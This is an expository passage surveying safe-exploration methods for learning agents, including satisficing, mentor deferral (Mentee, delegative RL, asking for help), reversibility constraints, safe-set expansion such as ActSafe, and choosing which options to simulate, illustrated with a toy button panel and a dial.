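Reflective stability requires the agent to rely on itself in both problems. The agent must therefore prefer 50% and 50% to 75% and 25% in the first problem, and the reverse in the second. This violates consequentialism, because the two problems offer the same two prospects and differ only in who presses.

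An agent with a single probability for each possibility avoids the contradiction. If it thinks the two equally likely, every row of the table gives the event a 50% chance, and the post's version of reflective stability imposes no requirement when the options are equal. The post suggests that reflective stability may need a looser definition, that being unable to assign a probability may not make sense, or that in some situations every way of behaving is wrong. It doesn't conclude that agents must have precise probabilities.

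One natural response is to give up strict consequentialism and let the agent care whether an option means following its own judgement. If the agent will face the same two buttons many times, it can also press A once to see which possibility is true. The conflict is most serious in one-off choices and in choices about actions the agent has not yet discovered, where it cannot run this test.

### Settling for good enough

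The stopping rule that needs the least information uses no probabilities. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes an agent that examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, a strategy now called *satisficing*. An alternative is satisfactory if it meets the agent's *aspiration level*, which tends to rise when good alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Simon also distinguishes the alternatives an agent considers from all those open to it, and suggests that an agent may look for more alternatives if it fails to find a satisfactory one.

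Simon's example is the sale of a house to buyers who make offers one after another. The seller can judge each offer by comparing it with an acceptance price, but setting the best acceptance price would require almost complete information about the offers still to come. Simon expects most sellers to start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers they receive.

Weitzman's stopping rule has the same form, with an aspiration level worked out from the prior. How much does it matter if an agent without a prior picks the wrong level? Suppose there is an unlimited supply of the boxes described earlier, with payoffs uniform on 0 to 1 and a fee of 0.02:

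| Aspiration level | Boxes opened on average | Average result after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.710 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −1.005 |

Aiming somewhat too low costs little, but aiming much too high is ruinous unless the agent lowers its sights as the fees mount up.

On the six-button panel, where the payoffs are 3, 5, 0, 9, 5 and 2, a person with an aspiration level of 9 stops exploring at the fourth button and earns 881 points in a hundred presses, slightly more than the 870 from exhaustive exploration. With a level of 5, the person stops exploring at the second button and earns only 498. Satisficing does not guarantee that the agent will find the best action on its list, and the loss from settling too early grows with every further press.

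*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they aren't. For example, someone who wants 10 points a press from the panel will try all six buttons and still be dissatisfied. If they then look for new actions instead of lowering their standards, they may find the pair of buttons that gives 50, which an exhaustive explorer working from the original list would never look for.

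## Learning about an action without taking it

An agent may leave an action untried because trying it would probably not be worthwhile, or because trying it could be fatal. In the second case, knowing what the action does would still be useful. The agent can sometimes find out from someone who already knows, from safe tests of similar actions, or from a model of the situation. But these sources don't cover every action, and they may miss the best one.

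Suppose the third button on the six-button panel burns out the circuit, while the other five still give rewards of 3, 5, 9, 5 and 2. The person doesn't know which button is dangerous, but they have a *mentor*, a trusted outsider who can choose a button for them. The mentor knows to avoid the third button, but out of habit presses only the first, second and fifth.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

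Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, offer an alternative called Mentee. It starts with one prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might follow. At each step it either hands the choice to the mentor or takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs. It defers with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{p_m}{m(m+1)},$$

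where $p_m$ is the average of $\eta V_{m,k}/m$ over $k = 0, 1, \dots, m-1$, with any value above 1 counted as 1. The quantity $V_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that Mentee, $k$ steps ago, expected to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring. It measures how far those steps would shift Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $\beta$ is always a valid probability. If mentoring offered a steady one bit of information per step, $\eta = 0.1$ would give a 10% chance of deferring. Averaging over $k$ keeps an estimate in use for as long as the lesson it describes, which gives Mentee a chance of completing a lesson that takes several steps.

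Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, $\beta$ goes to zero and Mentee's expected payoff from its present position eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from there. The proof assumes that the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that the total amount to learn is finite, and that Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded. If Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain information without limit, which is impossible because there is only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can predict what following the mentor would earn, so it would change its behaviour if it were earning less.

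The test used the grid of traps described earlier. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave 1 point three times in four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of its steps. It lost some points when the mentor led it away from a dispenser, because its approximate planner was slow to bring it back. The set-up suited Mentee, since the mentor never made a mistake about a trap and Mentee's prior covered exactly the type of policy the mentor followed.

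On the panel, Mentee learns from the mentor that the first button gives 3 points and that the second and fifth give 5. Its prior determines whether it tries the other three. If it is confident that an unpressed button gives about 4, it never presses one, so it misses the fourth button and loses 4 points a press. If it expects 10 from every unpressed button, it presses them itself and may begin with the third, which burns out the panel. Mentee satisfies the guarantee in both cases, because the mentor could get no points from a burnt-out panel either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that although Mentee's exploration is safe, bad generalisation can still lead it to a fatal action that it expects to be good.

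### Acting only on precedent

Kosoy's agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* closes that gap with a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This rule would keep it from ever pressing the third button on the panel, but also from ever pressing the fourth.

Kosoy's guarantee is still stronger than Mentee's. As the agent cares about a longer and longer future, its average regret goes to zero, even in environments with traps. The missing fourth button is consistent with this, because Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. The smaller that chance, the longer the agent may have to watch. If the mentor pressed the fourth button once in a hundred presses, 299 delegated presses would reveal it with 95% probability. If the mentor pressed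 it once in a million, the agent would need about three million. Until the mentor presses the button, the agent can't tell whether the mentor considers it dangerous, rarely uses it, or has never noticed it.

Plaut and colleagues also point out that Kosoy's result covers only finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment, and that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

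*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose caution comes from its beliefs instead of an outright ban. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. A parameter controls how many models stay in the set, and so how pessimistic the agent is. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes defers to a mentor. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, and in the limit it does at least as well as its mentor while deferring less and less.

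Such an agent won't press the fourth button as long as at least one model in its set predicts that doing so will burn out the circuit. With fewer models in its set, the agent is more likely to press the fourth button, but also more likely to press the third.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that requires an exact precedent must keep asking the mentor for help if it never meets the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent rely on precedents from similar situations. A learner trained on the mentor's answers proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learner has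 answers to train on.

This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi(s)$ be the mentor's action there. The assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*, is that for some constant $L$

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

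Acting on advice from $s'$ thus changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually need the same response. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity.

The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough that an agent could learn the policy if errors were harmless. Otherwise, an agent that rarely asks the mentor can do as badly as possible, even with local generalisation.

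Given both assumptions, the agent makes some mistakes, but each adds little risk. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent has a million choices to make. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it departs from the mentor's action about 32 times. It accepts only precedents within a distance of 0.001, so each departure adds at most $0.001L$ to the risk, and together they add at most about $0.03L$. With a longer horizon, the agent requires closer precedents from the start. It then makes more mistakes, but the risk each one adds falls faster than their number rises, so the total added risk shrinks towards zero.

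With $n$ numbers describing each situation and a horizon of $T$, the share of choices on which the agent asks for help is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Again leaving out constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million choices needing help | Horizon at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

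The agent becomes self-sufficient in the limit, but when each situation is described by ten numbers, this would take longer than any real agent could run. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier version of the method, has a tighter bound on the added risk but requires more questions, about 10% of a million choices in the one-number case. It left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards where some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can. The agent's average loss per step, compared with a mentor starting from the same state, goes to zero even with infinitely many states.

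The mentor is still the standard of comparison. This agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from its own rewards. If the mentor always pressed the first button, the agent would do the same and get 3 points per press, without learning that the second button gives 5.

A mentor can also watch the agent and veto its actions. The agent at the panel would then try the buttons in turn, the mentor would stop it before the third, and the agent would find the 9. Cohen and colleagues consider this a better solution than Mentee when the mentor can recognise a risky action as it arises. They doubt that mentors can do so in many complex environments, where a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Imitation is therefore safer than vetoes when the mentor has never pressed the third button and does not know that it is dangerous.

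### Keeping a way back

Without a mentor, the agent has to judge which actions are safe to try. Moldovan and Abbeel require an exploring agent to be able to return. A simple example is an experiment from an early version of their work, in which an agent explores a grid whose cells have heights from 1 to 5. It can step down any cliff but can't climb more than one level at a time. On entering a cell, it sees the heights of the cells around it. It may make a move only if the heights it has already seen guarantee a route back.

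Suppose an agent stands at height 3 beside a cell at height 1. The step down is forbidden at first because the agent can't climb back up two levels at once. If it then sees a cell at height 2 next to both, it learns from sight alone that the step is safe, since it can return through that cell. In Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the safe explorer mapped everything it could reach and return from, while a version of RMAX without the restriction got stuck in low ground.

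The safe explorer never takes a step it can't eventually reverse, however good the result would be, so it wouldn't enter even the pleasant locked room described earlier. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that whatever the agent is looking for lies within the area it can return from.

They suggest other definitions of safety for other settings. A chemical plant could experiment with its process as long as expected revenue covered expenses. This would rule out any setting expected to lose too much money, even one that was the first step towards a much better process. For a helicopter, experienced pilots could specify ranges of position and speed from which it would land safely if the controls shut down.

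### Widening a safe set

When effects vary smoothly across actions, trying one action can show whether others are safe, as sight can. Suppose the panel has a dial marked from 0 to 20 and a pressure gauge. The circuit burns out if the pressure exceeds 10, and turning the dial by one mark changes the pressure by at most 2. At 0 the gauge reads 4, so every setting up to 3 must be safe. The person turns the dial to 3, reads 6, and now knows that every setting up to 5 is safe. If the person then turns the dial to 5 and the gauge reads 9, the next step known to be safe is at most half a mark.

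If the pressure rises above 10 between marks 6 and 8, the person can never show that any setting beyond 8 is safe. They would never try 15, even if the pressure there is low and the payoff is the best available. The method also depends on the pressure changing by no more than 2 per mark. If it could change by 5 per mark, the first move, to 3, could take the pressure to 19.

In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues apply this reasoning to moves between states. If an action in one state led to some result, a similar action in a similar state must lead somewhere near that result. Each recorded move therefore limits the result of an untried action to a region, and the true result lies where all these regions overlap. The action is safe if every state in the overlap is safe, and a state with a safe action is also safe. The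 algorithm applies these rules until it finds no more safe states, then takes a safe action and repeats the process with the new evidence.

Because the environment isn't random, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. The agent needs an initial set of safe states and limits on how sharply results can change. Setting these limits too low invalidates the guarantee, while setting them too high only slows exploration.

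*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) deals with actions whose effects are random. Its agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and considers only policies whose expected cost stays below a limit under the worst of those models. Among these, it picks the policy whose results it is least certain about. Once it has explored enough, it turns to earning reward. With high probability, every policy it follows stays within the limit, and it ends up close to the best policy it could reach by widening the safe set. It never tries a better policy outside that set, like the setting at 15 on the dial.

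The agent must deliberately explore the edges of its safe set, even when they yield little reward, because it may need to go through them to find a better policy. In simulated tasks where rewards were rare, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only reward.

The limit applies to average cost, which is weaker than a ban on accidents. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty is acceptable. The agent also starts every episode afresh. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves a related guarantee, that the agent stays within its safety limit throughout learning and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

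In tests on a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes, while a version without the worst-case check did. Because of this caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less careful agents.

### Simulating options before acting

If the person at the panel had an accurate model of the circuit, they could try all six buttons in the model, where burning out the circuit does no damage, and then press the fourth button on the real panel. Exhaustive exploration would again be safe, though with six thousand buttons they might not have time to simulate every one.

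Icard, Cushman and Knobe, in *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, ask which options are worth simulating. Each action in their experiment succeeds with its own unknown probability. An agent gets up to 80 trials, of which every fifth is a real choice and the rest are simulations. They compare five ways of choosing what to simulate:

- actions that already look good;
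- actions that look bad;
- actions whose results would be most informative;
- actions that score well on a mixture of promise and uncertainty;
- actions picked at random.

With 10, 25 or 100 actions and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, agents that favoured promising actions chose better afterwards than agents that picked at random. The purely information-seeking agent, whose search is closest to trying everything, did slightly worse than random. Adding a preference for promising actions greatly improved its results, since knowing exactly how bad the worst actions are doesn't help an agent choose the best one.

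The exception was a set of 25 actions, nearly all of them poor and a few very good. An agent that favoured actions that looked good tended to settle on the first one that stood out and miss a better one. The information-seeking agent tried them all and eventually found the best. With 100 actions this advantage disappeared, because trying them all took too long.

The choice of what to simulate also mattered less when the agent could reconsider options at the moment of decision. With 25 actions and 25 trials, the choice made a clear difference if the agent could reconsider only one option, a still noticeable difference with four, and no difference with about ten.

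In principle, an agent that favours actions with high estimated success rates never rules any action out. But under the formula that Icard and colleagues use, an action with an estimate of 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to come up for simulation as one with an estimate of 0.5, so over 80 trials an excellent action with an unlucky early result may never come up again.

In these experiments a simulated trial is as informative as a real one, which is a generous assumption. A simulator that wrongly adds the buttons' separate payoffs will undervalue the 50-point pair no matter how many times the person simulates it.

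### Does this only move the risk elsewhere?

Somebody had to find out that the third button burns out the circuit before an agent could learn it from a mentor or a simulator. Perhaps the mentor once lost a panel that way, and the simulator's builder needed data from somewhere. Experiments by As and colleagues with camera images show the same problem. A newly created neural network can't tell what is safe, so they first gave each agent 200,000 steps of practice in which violations didn't count. ActSafe then broke the safety limit much less often than the other methods, but the risk taken in learning includes the practice period.

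Relying on a mentor also exposes the agent to the mentor's errors. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe at each choice survives a million choices only 37% of the time, and an agent that matches the mentor has about the same chance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* accepts this limitation and suggests that it may be better not to use such an agent where no mentor is almost always safe.

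Moving the risk doesn't remove it, as the objection says, but can make it much smaller. After one panel burns out, every later user can be told about the third button. A supervised practice period can take place where somebody can repair the damage. Even an imperfect simulator helps a great deal. In the earlier example with a 1% risk of death per action, the best plan was to try about ten actions, which gave a value of 0.822. Suppose a simulator catches 99% of the fatal actions and rejects no safe ones. Only about one in ten thousand of the actions that pass is then fatal, so the agent can try about a hundred of them, and the plan's value rises to 0.980.

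This calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are independent. A simulator that doesn't model overheating will pass every button that overheats the circuit. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently general agent trained in a laboratory will eventually meet situations that the laboratory didn't contain, so they let the agent ask for help after it leaves.

This kind of help isn't available when an action is new to everyone. If nobody has ever pressed the fourth button, and it resembles no other button, the mentor has no experience of it and the simulator has no data on it. The agent can never press it, or somebody can test it on a panel they are willing to lose.
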